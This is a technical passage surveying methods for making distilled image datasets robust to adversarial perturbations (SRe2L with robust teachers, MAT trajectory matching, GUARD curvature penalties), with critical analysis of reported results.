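The teacher thus affects the student through both the images and the labels, so a robust teacher might pass on some of its robustness through each. Making the teacher robust also avoids the three-level problem, since the attacks take place only during the squeeze step. However, the method never attacks the student while making the set, so it relies on distillation to pass on the teacher's robustness.

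### The failure with an adversarially trained teacher

Xue and colleagues tried this on ImageNette. They trained the SRe2L teacher on PGD examples with a budget of only 1/255 and tested students at the same budget. The teacher and students were all ResNet-18s.

| Distilled set | Clean | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L, 1 IPC | 27.97% | 18.62% | 12.12% |
| With adversarially trained teacher, 1 IPC | 11.61% | 11.18% | 10.03% |
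| SRe2L, 10 IPC | 42.42% | 22.77% | 4.99% |
| With adversarially trained teacher, 10 IPC | 12.81% | 11.46% | 9.96% |

At 10 IPC, accuracy under AutoAttack doubles from 4.99% to 9.96%, but this is no real gain because always giving the same answer would score about 10%. Clean accuracy falls from 42.42% to 12.81%. The drop rate still improves from 88% to 22%, which would hide the failure.

The collapse is surprisingly large, because a budget of 1/255 is the smallest in common use and adversarial training with small budgets normally lowers clean accuracy by only a few points. Xue and colleagues suggest that the cause is the "cross-over mixture" problem, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2020 for ordinary adversarial training. An attack can push images of one class into the region of another, so the classes mix and the network learns worse boundaries between them. Xue and colleagues suppose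 that distillation makes this worse, because a few synthetic images have a very different distribution from the original data.

They present this as a hypothesis and do not test it. It also does not obviously fit the experiment. The attacks perturb the real images during the squeeze step, but too little to make many of them look like another class. The synthetic images are never perturbed, so any mixing could reach them only through the teacher's weights and recorded statistics. If mixing were the cause, the teacher should already have poor clean accuracy. Measuring that accuracy would be the simplest check, and repeating the experiment with several smaller and larger perturbation budgets would show whether the collapse worsens as the attack gets stronger.

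Several other causes are possible. The normalisation layers record averages and variances over adversarial images, which may be bad targets for synthetic images that should resemble clean ones. The recover step's settings were chosen for an ordinary teacher and may not work with a different one. According to *Hard Labels In!*, without real images to guide it, the recover step also tends to produce images that match the recorded statistics but lack variety and detail. This weakness could add to either problem.

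Other results suggest that robust teachers are usable in principle. Ilyas and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network to produce their robustified images, which gave good clean accuracy, though with 50,000 images. Xue and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains the teacher to have a less curved loss and reaches 57.93% clean accuracy at 10 IPC in the same SRe2L procedure. They write that adversarial training has limitations across various distillation methods, but their detailed results cover one method, one dataset, one training budget and two set sizes. These results do show that simply swapping in an adversarially trained teacher can fail badly. Trajectory matching has similar problems when its expert trajectories come from adversarial training without smoothing.

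Adversarial training also made each iteration 35 to 53 times slower than in the original SRe2L, in Xue and colleagues' measurements on two kinds of GPU. The usual seven rounds of PGD would make it about eight times slower, so their attack probably used many more rounds or ran inefficiently. A maker of distilled data would need to do this training only once per teacher, but here it produced no usable robustness.

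### Adversarial training on a finished distilled set

A user can also run adversarial training on the distilled images without changing the distillation method. Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with six distillation methods. They report the results using their CREI score, which combines attack success and attack time. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose.

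| Training data | Targeted, ordinary training | Targeted, adversarial training | Untargeted, ordinary training | Untargeted, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 24.91 | 50.54 | 25.12 | 41.33 |
| DC | 29.35 | 52.30 | 26.70 | 37.39 |
| DSA | 36.43 | 55.56 | 27.75 | 37.59 |
| MTT | 32.26 | 50.96 | 26.26 | 33.13 |
| DM | 36.01 | 57.21 | 28.32 | 37.34 |
| IDM | 27.75 | 54.67 | 28.46 | 39.05 |
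| BACON | 33.05 | 56.18 | 27.20 | 37.25 |

Adversarial training raises every score. Under untargeted attacks, it raises the full data's score by 16 points, from the lowest to the highest, and the distilled sets' scores by 7 to 11. Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps more as the dataset grows, which agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks need many examples. The results are less clear under targeted attacks, where IDM gains slightly more than the full data and all six distilled sets still score higher than the full data after adversarial training.

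These scores do not show how many attacked images the models classify correctly. Suppose adversarial training lowers a model's clean accuracy from 60% to 30% and leaves its robust accuracy at 5%. The attack success rate falls from 55% to 25%. If the highest rate in the comparison stays the same, the robustness part of the score rises, although the model is no more accurate under attack. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so some of the improvement in the table could come from this effect. Clean and robust accuracy for each set size would show whether it does.

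The distilled images may also be poorly suited to adversarial training. Ordinary distillation optimizes their pixels for a network that will train on them unmodified, so perturbations of up to 8/255 could overwrite faint patterns that make the images useful for training. This might contribute to the smaller untargeted gains, but the small number of examples could explain them equally well.

Adversarial training on a distilled set takes a modest amount of computation in absolute terms. Training for 1,000 epochs on 500 distilled images takes 500,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, and seven PGD steps per image raise this to four million. Adversarial training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs would take 80 million, twenty times as many. Adversarial training on the distilled set also lets users choose the attack budget, which a set with built-in robustness doesn't.

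But users lose much of what makes distilled data attractive. Every training run becomes eight times slower. An architecture search that trains a thousand networks would have to attack each one throughout training. Each user also needs the code and experience to run adversarial training well.

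## Matching the training trajectories of an adversarially trained model

Trajectory matching offers a way to do the adversarial training beforehand, so that users of the distilled dataset don't have to. It optimizes the distilled images so that a network trained on them ends up with weights close to those saved from networks trained on the full dataset. If those earlier networks were adversarially trained, the distilled images should in principle lead a new network to robust weights.

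### Trajectory matching step by step

Cazenavette and colleagues first train 200 networks on the real CIFAR-10 images and save each network's weights after every epoch as an expert trajectory. Write $\theta^*_t$ for an expert's weights after epoch $t$. The synthetic images start as copies of real ones, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an expert at random, and a random starting epoch $t$ up to a fixed limit.
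2. Copy the weights $\theta^*_t$ into a second network, the student.
3. Train the student for $N$ ordinary steps on the synthetic images.
4. Compare the student's weights with the expert's weights $M$ epochs after the starting point.
5. Send the gradient of the difference back through all $N$ steps, and adjust the synthetic pixels to reduce it.

If $\hat\theta_k$ stands for the student's weights after $k$ steps, the third step is

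$$\hat\theta_{k+1}=\hat\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(S,\hat\theta_k),\qquad \hat\theta_0=\theta^*_t,$$

and the loss in the fourth is

$$L_{\text{match}}=\frac{\|\hat\theta_N-\theta^*_{t+M}\|_2^2}{\|\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\|_2^2}.$$

The algorithm adjusts the learning rate $\eta$ along with the pixels. To distill 10 images per class, Cazenavette and colleagues use $N=30$, $M=2$ and starting epochs up to 20, so 30 steps on 100 synthetic images have to change the weights in the same way as two passes through 50,000 real ones.

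Suppose a network has only two weights, and the expert moves from $(1.0, 2.0)$ to $(1.6, 2.8)$, a squared distance of $0.36+0.64=1$. A student that ends at $(1.5, 2.6)$ misses the target by a squared distance of $0.01+0.04=0.05$, so the loss is $0.05/1=0.05$. A student that never moved would have a loss of 1. Later in training, the expert might move only a tenth as far. A student that missed by the same proportion would then have a squared error of 0.0005, but dividing by the expert's squared distance of 0.01 again gives a loss of 0.05. Without the division, late parts of the trajectory would hardly affect the pixels.

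The limit on starting epochs has a similar purpose: it excludes the end of training, when the expert's parameter changes become small and uninformative. Cazenavette and colleagues found that starting there produces worse images. Too low a limit also makes the images worse, because they are then never optimized to reproduce the middle of training.

Training the experts takes most of the computing time. All 200 took about eight GPU hours, while 10,000 rounds of distillation at 10 images per class took about 100 minutes. Adversarial training with seven-step PGD would raise the eight hours to roughly 64.

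A student that started from an expert's initial weights and exactly matched every stretch of the expert's training trajectory would be as robust as the expert, but in practice some error remains on each stretch.

### Errors that build up during training

During distillation, the student returns to an expert's exact weights before every stretch. The eventual user starts from new random weights and trains on synthetic images throughout, so an error made early on affects everything that follows. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing the Accumulated Trajectory Error to Improve Dataset Distillation*, write the gap between student and expert after stretch $k$ as $e_k$ and show that

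$$e_{k+1}=e_k+I_k+\delta_{k+1}.$$

Here $\delta_{k+1}$ is the error that a student would make if it started the next stretch from the expert's exact weights, and $I_k$ is the further error that comes from starting from different weights. Distillation reduces $\delta_{k+1}$ but does not account for $I_k$.

To demonstrate the effect, Du and colleagues trained networks on distilled CIFAR-100 with 10 images per class, starting from an expert's weights at different epochs. Networks that started from epoch 0 reached 35.4% accuracy, and those that started from epoch 40 reached 42.1% with far fewer steps on synthetic data. Part of this difference must come from what the expert had learned from real images in those 40 epochs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the accumulated error.

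Their remedy, Flat Trajectory Distillation (FTD), changes how the experts learn. It trains them to minimize

$$L(D,\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|u\|_2\le\rho}\big[L(D,\theta+u)-L(D,\theta)\big],$$

where $u$ is a small change to the weights, $\rho$ is its largest allowed length and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expert then passes through regions where slightly wrong weights do little damage. On CIFAR-10 this raised clean accuracy at 50 IPC from 71.6% to 73.8%. The formula looks like adversarial training, but the worst-case change applies to the weights and not to the image, so an expert trained this way need not resist adversarial examples.

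Du and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the student's starting weights during distillation, so that training on the images would itself correct such errors. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.6% to 72.7% at 50 IPC but fell from 65.4% to 63.2% at 10 IPC. They suggest that a small set cannot hold the extra information needed to handle a wider range of starting points. Small sets may have similar difficulty matching adversarially trained experts.

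*Dataset Distillation by Automatic Training Trajectories* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) changed the student's side of the comparison. Earlier methods use the same number of steps $N$ for every stretch, although experts move at different speeds. Take the two-weight expert above, whose target is $(1.6, 2.8)$, and suppose the student reaches $(1.6, 2.7)$ after 20 steps and $(1.9, 3.0)$ after 30. The squared error is 0.01 at step 20 and 0.13 at step 30. With $N$ fixed at 30, the algorithm would change the images to correct an overshoot, even though they had brought the student very close to the target by step 20.

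Their method, Automatic Training Trajectories (ATT), measures the distance after every step and sends the gradient back from the closest one:

$$N=\arg\min_{k\le N_{\max}}\|\hat\theta_k-\theta^*_{t+M}\|_2^2.$$

At 10 IPC on CIFAR-10, this gave 67.7% clean accuracy, against 65.4% for the original method. The gain was larger for networks not used in the distillation, such as an AlexNet, which went from 34.2% to 43.6%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a fixed $N$ overfits the images to the particular experts.

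### Why adversarially trained experts are hard to match

*Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (Lai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAT, which combines ATT with experts trained on PGD examples at a budget of 4/255. The simplest version, which only replaces the experts, lowered both clean and robust accuracy. At 10 IPC on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 55.28% to 50.62%, and accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 4/255 fell from 5.55% to 4.80%. The loss of clean accuracy was much smaller than the collapse Xue and colleagues saw when they gave SRe2L an adversarially trained teacher, but here too the student did not gain the experts' robustness.

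Lai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of matching to rapid changes in the experts' weights. Their plots show that the weights vary more during adversarial training than during ordinary training. Larger movements are not necessarily harder to match, though, because the loss divides by the distance the expert travels and the student's learning rate can adjust. Matching becomes difficult if the movements are also erratic, because a student trained on a fixed set of images cannot reproduce them.

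For example, suppose each weight of an expert rises steadily by 0.1 per epoch, but each time the expert is saved, the weight is randomly 0.5 above or below that trend. Over two epochs the trend contributes a change of 0.2, but the recorded change may be 0.2, 1.2 or $-0.8$. At best, the images bring the student to the trend, which leaves a squared error of $0.5^2=0.25$ per weight. The matching loss divides this error by the squared distance the expert travels, which averages 0.54, so the loss can't fall below about 0.46. If the random part shrinks to 0.05, the minimum falls to about 0.06.

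Another difficulty would remain even with steadier weights, because the student's images stay fixed while the expert's adversarial examples change. The same images would have to reproduce the effect of adversarial examples made for epoch 2 when the student starts there, and of quite different ones when it starts at epoch 20.

### Smoothing the experts with a moving average

MAT deals with the erratic movements by saving an exponential moving average of each expert's weights in place of the weights themselves. After training step $k$, with $x'$ the adversarial version of the training image $x$,

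$$\theta_k=\theta_{k-1}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_{k-1},x',y),\qquad \bar\theta_k=\beta\,\bar\theta_{k-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_k.$$

The decay $\beta$ is slightly below 1. In these formulas the average $\bar\theta_k$ doesn't affect the adversarial training, which continues from $\theta_k$. The averages saved at the end of each epoch form the trajectory that training on the synthetic images has to reproduce. FTD also uses a moving average, but of the synthetic images, and it adds less than one percentage point of accuracy in Du and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests.

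Weights from $j$ steps ago contribute to the average in proportion to $\beta^j$, so the average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. How many epochs this is depends on the batch size, which Lai and colleagues do not give for their experts. One epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 196 steps with a batch size of 256 and 391 steps with a batch size of 128, both common choices. The last column below assumes that the average starts at the random initial weights, with no later correction for this.

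| Decay $\beta$ | Steps covered | Epochs, batches of 256 | Epochs, batches of 128 | Share of starting weights left after 20 epochs, batches of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 51 | 26 | 68% |

Lai and colleagues found little difference between decays of 0.99 and 0.999, but 0.9999 gave worse results. They say that such a high decay degrades the expert trajectory. It would do so because the average lags behind the weights, by about the number of steps it covers when the weights drift steadily. With batches of 256, a decay of 0.9999 covers more steps than a whole run of 50 epochs, the length of the experts' training in Du and colleagues' experiment. At epoch 20, the averaged expert would still be two-thirds random starting weights. Even with batches of 128, the share would be 46%, so the synthetic images would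 be optimized to match a network that had hardly begun to learn.

### Whether smoothing eases the match or improves the expert

Lai and colleagues tested the two changes separately at 10 IPC on CIFAR-10. The attack is again ten rounds of PGD at 4/255.

| Experts | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.28% | 5.55% |
| Adversarially trained | 50.62% | 4.80% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 51.65% | 7.03% |
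| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 53.03% | 11.85% |

Smoothing adds about seven points of robust accuracy and more than two points of clean accuracy when the experts are adversarially trained. With ordinary experts, it adds only one and a half points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by more than three and a half points. At least with these settings, how much smoothing helps trajectory matching depends on how the experts were trained.

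Lai and colleagues' main explanation is that a small set of images can follow a smooth trajectory more closely. They show that smoothed experts change less from epoch to epoch, but smoothing almost guarantees this, because each step moves the average by only a small fraction of its distance from the current weights. The matching loss with and without smoothing would be more direct evidence, but they do not report it.

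Work on ordinary distillation gives the explanation some support. *AST* (2023) smooths experts trained with momentum by adding a gradient penalty and a clipped loss to their training. On CIFAR-100, its method needed 500 rounds of distillation to reach about the same accuracy as the original trajectory matching reached after 5,000. But *AST* aimed to make the experts both smoother and better, so either change could explain the faster progress.

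The other possibility is that smoothing produces a more robust expert. Averaging cancels some of the noise in the weights that comes from training on random batches, and the averaged network is often better than the network at any single step. Lai and colleagues also say that smoothing leads to flatter minima, which improve generalization and robustness. The student might then end up more robust without following its expert any more closely. Attacking the experts before and after smoothing would test this, but the paper gives no such figures.

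MAT's experts can be trained with different types of adversarial training. They are usually trained on PGD examples alone. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the model's predictions. MART gives more weight to examples that the model misclassifies. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with one image per class.

| Training of the experts | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
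|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.30% | 5.58% |
| PGD examples | 35.96% | 14.33% |
| TRADES | 36.09% | 7.27% |
| MART | 35.50% | 9.99% |

Researchers developed TRADES and MART to improve on plain PGD training, and networks trained with them on full datasets are usually at least as robust as PGD-trained ones. Yet sets distilled from TRADES and MART experts give much less robustness than sets distilled from PGD experts, which suggests that a more robust expert does not automatically produce a more robust student. This evidence is weak, because Lai and colleagues may have tuned their settings for PGD training, and they do not report how robust the three kinds of expert were. The TRADES result also has a spread of 9.87 points in clean accuracy over five networks, about ten times the spread of the others, so either that figure is a misprint or some of the networks trained very badly.

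A moving average also makes the saved expert resemble an earlier stage of training. This delay is unlikely to explain the gain, although it might help small distilled sets, since *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* found that early parts of a trajectory suit them best. A decay of 0.99 delays the expert by only about half an epoch, yet it worked about as well as 0.999, which delays it by several epochs.

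Matching Convexified Trajectories, a method that Liu and Du describe in their survey, could separate the two main explanations. It replaces the expert's zigzag path with a straight line from its first weights to its last. With an adversarially trained expert, this would remove the erratic movements but leave the final network exactly as robust. Any large gain in the student's robustness would then have to come from the path being easier to match.

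### How much robustness the images pass on

The next table compares MAT with ATT, which differs only in using unsmoothed experts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten rounds of PGD. The perturbation budget is 4/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 2/255 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset and IPC | ATT | MAT | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 37.30%, 5.58% | 35.96%, 14.33% | 10% |
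| CIFAR-10, 10 | 55.28%, 5.55% | 53.04%, 11.85% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 64.35%, 2.87% | 62.86%, 10.72% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 14.57%, 2.68% | 17.58%, 4.11% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 29.50%, 2.26% | 34.21%, 4.53% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 | 35.09%, 1.31% | 39.52%, 3.98% | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 | 11.56%, 0.01% | 12.22%, 1.67% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 50 | 23.49%, 0.98% | 22.06%, 4.21% | 0.5% |

MAT is more robust than ATT in every row, and on CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy is less than two and a half points lower. But its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to the 10% that a model would get by always giving the same answer, and at 50 IPC it exceeds 10% by less than the spread between the five networks tested. The model does not behave like one that always gives the same answer, since it classifies 62.86% of clean images correctly and about 17% of those stay correct under attack, compared with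 about 4% for ATT's model. The improvement is real, but it would be of almost no use to somebody who expects attacks at this budget.

On CIFAR-100, MAT is further above a classifier that always predicts the same class, with about four times its accuracy. At 10 IPC, though, MAT's robust accuracy is only slightly higher than that of gradient matching without any defence (4.53% against 4.04%). Its lead in clean accuracy is larger, at almost ten points.

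Li and colleagues report Tiny ImageNet results for ordinary distillation methods under the same type of attack and the same budget as in MAT's evaluation. At 50 IPC, D4M, which includes no defence, has 42.89% clean accuracy and 3.14% accuracy under PGD. MAT has 4.21% under PGD, but its clean accuracy is only about half of D4M's. The two groups trained their networks differently, so MAT's one-point lead in robust accuracy may not be meaningful.

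All of these results are well below what adversarial training achieves directly. The small adversarially trained network of Tsilivis and colleagues kept 31.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, while MAT keeps 11% to 14% against perturbations half as large. If MAT's experts are similarly robust to that network, most of their robustness does not transfer to the student. Training the experts against attacks stronger than 4/255 lowers both clean and robust accuracy.

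Lai and colleagues passed images from three classes of the distilled CIFAR-10 sets through an ordinarily trained network and plotted the resulting features in two dimensions. The classes formed separate groups for the original trajectory matching and for FTD, but were mixed together for MAT. They conclude that MAT's images resemble adversarial examples. The images may instead lack the non-robust features that an ordinary network uses to tell classes apart, which would fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues, or they may be less clear. Passing the same images through an adversarially trained network would help decide between these explanations, because that network should still separate the classes if the images contain robust features.

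### Transfer to other networks

Lai and colleagues also trained three other architectures on 1-IPC CIFAR-10 sets they had made with the small convolutional network. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255.

| Network trained on the images | Original trajectory matching | MAT |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 38.61%, 6.48% | 35.96%, 14.33% |
| AlexNet | 17.15%, 7.54% | 19.31%, 11.75% |
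| VGG11 | 25.37%, 2.28% | 29.01%, 5.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 28.24%, 2.07% | 30.68%, 7.06% |

MAT's images give higher robust accuracy on every network, and higher clean accuracy on the three that took no part in the distillation. So the images contain information that is useful beyond the network used to distill them. However, VGG11 and ResNet-18 are less accurate under attack than a model that always predicts the same class, and AlexNet's 11.75% exceeds that baseline by less than the spread between its five runs. The test also covers only the smallest distilled set. Larger sets train more accurate networks, but MAT's robustness on the small network falls as the set grows from 1 to 50 IPC, so its images could transfer better or worse at those sizes.

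### Problems with the evaluation

The ordinary methods do worse in this comparison than in their original papers. At 10 IPC on CIFAR-10, ATT has 55.28% clean accuracy here and 67.7% in its original paper, while FTD has 45.16% here and 66.6% in its original paper. Lai and colleagues expected slight differences because they left out ZCA whitening, a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixel values. Leaving it out was reasonable because an attack budget is easiest to interpret on the original pixel scale.

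The size of the gap suggests that the methods needed new settings as well. Cazenavette and colleagues report that experts trained without whitening take much longer to converge, so distillation has to use later starting epochs. They matched or exceeded their whitened results with this adjustment, but without it, accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 1 IPC fell from 24.3% to 19.1%. Lai and colleagues do not say whether they made the adjustment. MAT might also improve with better settings, so it could still be the more robust method. Its higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is less convincing, because ATT originally reached 44.2% at 10 IPC, ten points more than MAT does here.

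The only test that includes AutoAttack has a more serious problem. The table's caption gives the size of the distilled sets as 10 IPC, but the text gives it as 1 IPC. The text is probably right, because the clean and PGD accuracies are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for 1 IPC. The table also labels the baseline as ATT, but the numbers belong to the original trajectory matching. With those corrections, the results at 4/255 are as follows.

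| Distilled set, CIFAR-10 at 1 IPC | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trajectory matching | 38.61% | 14.20% | 6.48% | 8.21% |
| MAT | 35.96% | 16.08% | 14.33% | 12.21% |

The baseline is more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, which should not happen, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks is a stronger form of PGD. The 1.7-point difference is larger than the spread reported for either figure. Lai and colleagues may have run AutoAttack on different networks or different test images, or with settings that weakened it. Any of these could also have affected MAT's result of 12.21%, so it may be too high, and it is only about two points above what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer.

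In MAT's row, as expected, the one-step attack does the least damage and AutoAttack the most, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack is small. MAT therefore shows no obvious gradient masking at 1 IPC, unlike the networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on adv-KIP images. At 10 and 50 IPC, Lai and colleagues used only PGD. The networks at those sizes fit their training images for 500 epochs and may become more confident, so testing them with AutoAttack would be more useful than further PGD results.

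Later research has not yet filled these gaps. Li and colleagues, who published their robust method in 2026, did not test MAT, and the only trajectory matching in their comparison uses ordinary experts. *Robust Trajectory Distillation* (2026) also changes how the experts are trained, but it deals with wrong labels in the real dataset and involves no adversarial attacks. It gives less weight to examples that seem unreliable.

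Lai and colleagues also haven't tried MAT on images larger than 64 by 64 pixels. Li and colleagues' results for ordinary trajectory matching show that robust accuracy at higher resolution depends heavily on the choice of classes. At 10 IPC and a budget of 2/255, accuracy under PGD is 23.6% on ImageNette, whose classes are easy to tell apart, but only 4.0% on ImageWoof, which consists of ten dog breeds. A gain of a few points from MAT could double the robust accuracy on ImageWoof but would make little difference on ImageNette.

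## Penalizing the curvature of the loss during distillation

GUARD (Geometric regUlarization for Adversarial Robust Dataset) also changes the teacher network used to distill the images, but without adversarial training. Xue and colleagues built it after an adversarially trained teacher had failed in SRe2L. They train the teacher so that its loss rises at a steady rate as an image changes, instead of curving sharply upwards.

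### Why curvature matters

The idea comes from *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018). They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples and measured how the loss around test images changed. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on an image $x$, with the weights and the label held fixed. Its gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ gives the slope, and its Hessian matrix $H$, which contains the second derivatives with respect to the pixels, describes how the slope changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has 3,072 eigenvalues, each the curvature in one direction. A few were large in the original network, and fine-tuning made them much smaller.

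Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between weak and strong attacks. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under twenty rounds of PGD. The fine-tuned network kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already points close to the worst perturbation, so further rounds add little.

A single direction is enough to show why curvature helps an attacker. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the model misclassifies the image. If the slope is $g$ and the curvature is $\kappa$, moving a distance $r$ raises the loss by $gr+\tfrac12\kappa r^2$, so the attacker needs

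$$r=\frac{g}{\kappa}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\kappa c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

With $g=1$ and $c=1$, the distance is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when $\kappa=4$ and 0.33 when $\kappa=12$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that, if the loss is locally quadratic, no perturbation shorter than this distance can succeed in many dimensions either, with $g$ as the length of the gradient and $\kappa$ as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A steeper slope also shortens the distance, but they warn that penalizing the slope can give false security through gradient masking.

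They then penalized curvature directly while fine-tuning on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training. A larger network had 41.4% accuracy under twenty rounds of PGD, 41.1% under a hundred, and 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients, so there was no obvious gradient masking. A curvature penalty can therefore make a network robust when it trains on real images, but GUARD works only if a student trained solely on the distilled images also becomes robust.

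### The bound behind GUARD

Xue and colleagues start from the second-order expansion of the loss around a real image:

$$\ell(x+v)\approx\ell(x)+\nabla\ell(x)^{\top}v+\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv.$$

Here $v$ is the attacker's perturbation, with Euclidean length at most $\rho$. The middle term is largest when $v$ points along the gradient, which gives $\rho\|\nabla\ell(x)\|$. The last term is at most $\tfrac12\rho^2\kappa(x)$, where $\kappa(x)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Adding the two maxima bounds the adversarial loss $\ell_{\text{adv}}$, which is the highest value of the expansion within the attacker's reach:

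$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(x)\le\ell(x)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|+\tfrac12\,\rho^2\kappa(x).$$

The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, because one perturbation then achieves both maxima.

The next step goes from real images to a synthetic image $x'$ of class $c$. Let $\varphi$ be a function that extracts features from an image, and let $\mathbb{E}_c$ be the average over real images of that class. Distillation should place the features of $x'$ near the average features of the class, within some distance $\sigma$:

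$$\|\varphi(x')-\mathbb{E}_c\,\varphi(x)\|\le\sigma.$$

If moving a distance $\sigma$ in feature space changes the adversarial loss by at most $C\sigma$, for some constant $C$, the final bound is

$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(x')\le\mathbb{E}_c\,\ell(x)+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_c\|\nabla\ell(x)\|+\tfrac12\,\rho^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\,\kappa(x)+C\sigma.$$

The four terms on the right are the clean loss on real images, the slope, the curvature and the mismatch between synthetic and real features. Xue and colleagues argue that distillation already keeps the clean loss and the feature mismatch small. They drop the slope term and design GUARD to reduce the curvature.

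### Weaknesses in the argument

The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the image, so that blending two images never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. This allows the average image of a class to stand in for the class. The losses of real networks are far from convex. With two classes, convexity for both labels would force the boundary between them to be flat, as it is for a linear classifier. The proof also needs a linear, invertible feature extractor, which deep networks don't have. Xue and colleagues concede that these assumptions are "relatively strong" but reply that lowering the curvature improves robustness in their experiments.

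Dropping the slope term is harder to justify. It grows with $\rho$, while the curvature term grows with $\rho^2$, so the slope dominates for small perturbations. With a radius $\rho$ of 0.1, a gradient of length 2 and a curvature of 20, the slope term is 0.2 and the curvature term is 0.1. At a radius of 0.01, the terms are 0.02 and 0.001. Without the slope term, the right-hand side is no longer guaranteed to exceed the adversarial loss.

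Xue and colleagues reply that a convex loss has small gradients near its minimum, but the curvature can shrink there too. For a linear two-class classifier with weights $w$ that gives the correct class probability $p$, the gradient of the loss has length $(1-p)\|w\|$ and the curvature is $p(1-p)\|w\|^2$. As the classifier becomes more confident, both fall towards zero at about the same rate, so the gradient term remains just as important relative to the curvature term.

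The values of $\rho$ used in practice favour GUARD. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.5. At that radius, the same gradient would contribute about 3 and the same curvature about 23. Which term matters more depends on the gradient and curvature of a trained network, and Xue and colleagues do not report either term.

A more basic problem is that the bound limits the adversarial loss on the synthetic images, while a user needs robustness on real ones. Suppose an image has one pixel, the loss is $x^2$, and the real images are $-3$ and $3$. If the pixel itself is the feature, a synthetic image at 0 matches the average of the real images perfectly. With $\rho=0.1$, its adversarial loss is 0.01, but the average over the real images is 9.61. The bound holds, since its right-hand side is also 9.61, but the low loss on the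 synthetic image doesn't imply a low loss on the real ones. Xue and colleagues nevertheless conclude that future methods can concentrate on making models robust to attacks on the distilled images and expect that robustness to transfer to real images.

The bound also applies to one network at a time. GUARD lowers the curvature of the teacher, but the user trains a student with different weights. The evidence that this helps the student is a plot of the Hessian's eigenvalues at real images, where the model trained on GUARD's data has lower curvature than the one trained on ordinary distilled data.

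### Turning the bound into a penalty

Computing the whole Hessian would be too slow, so GUARD estimates the curvature from two gradients. If $u$ is the direction of greatest curvature, with length 1, then for a small step $h$

$$\kappa(x)\approx\left\|\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hu)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}\right\|.$$

Finding $u$ would itself take many gradient computations. GUARD uses the direction of the gradient instead, $z=\nabla\ell(x)/\|\nabla\ell(x)\|$, and trains the teacher to minimize

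$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and absorbs the division by $h$.

The gradient is a reasonable substitute for $u$, though an imperfect one at first. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.43 between the two directions in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. Two random directions would give about 0.02. The penalty includes at least $0.43^2$, or 18%, of the squared largest curvature at a cosine of 0.43, and at least 81% at 0.90.

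The step $h$ should not be too small, because in a network that is linear within each small region of inputs, a tiny step would miss the change in slope from one region to the next. Xue and colleagues chose $h=3$ and $\lambda=100$ in preliminary experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of length 3 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by about 2/255, so the penalty covers about twice the distance an attacker with a budget of 1/255 can move.

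In SRe2L, the penalty is applied only in the squeeze step, where the teacher trains on real images for 50 epochs. The recover step then optimizes the synthetic images for 2,000 iterations as usual. The student trains on them for 300 epochs without any penalty or attack, so the user's training run takes no more compute than with ordinary SRe2L.

### Results at a budget of 1/255

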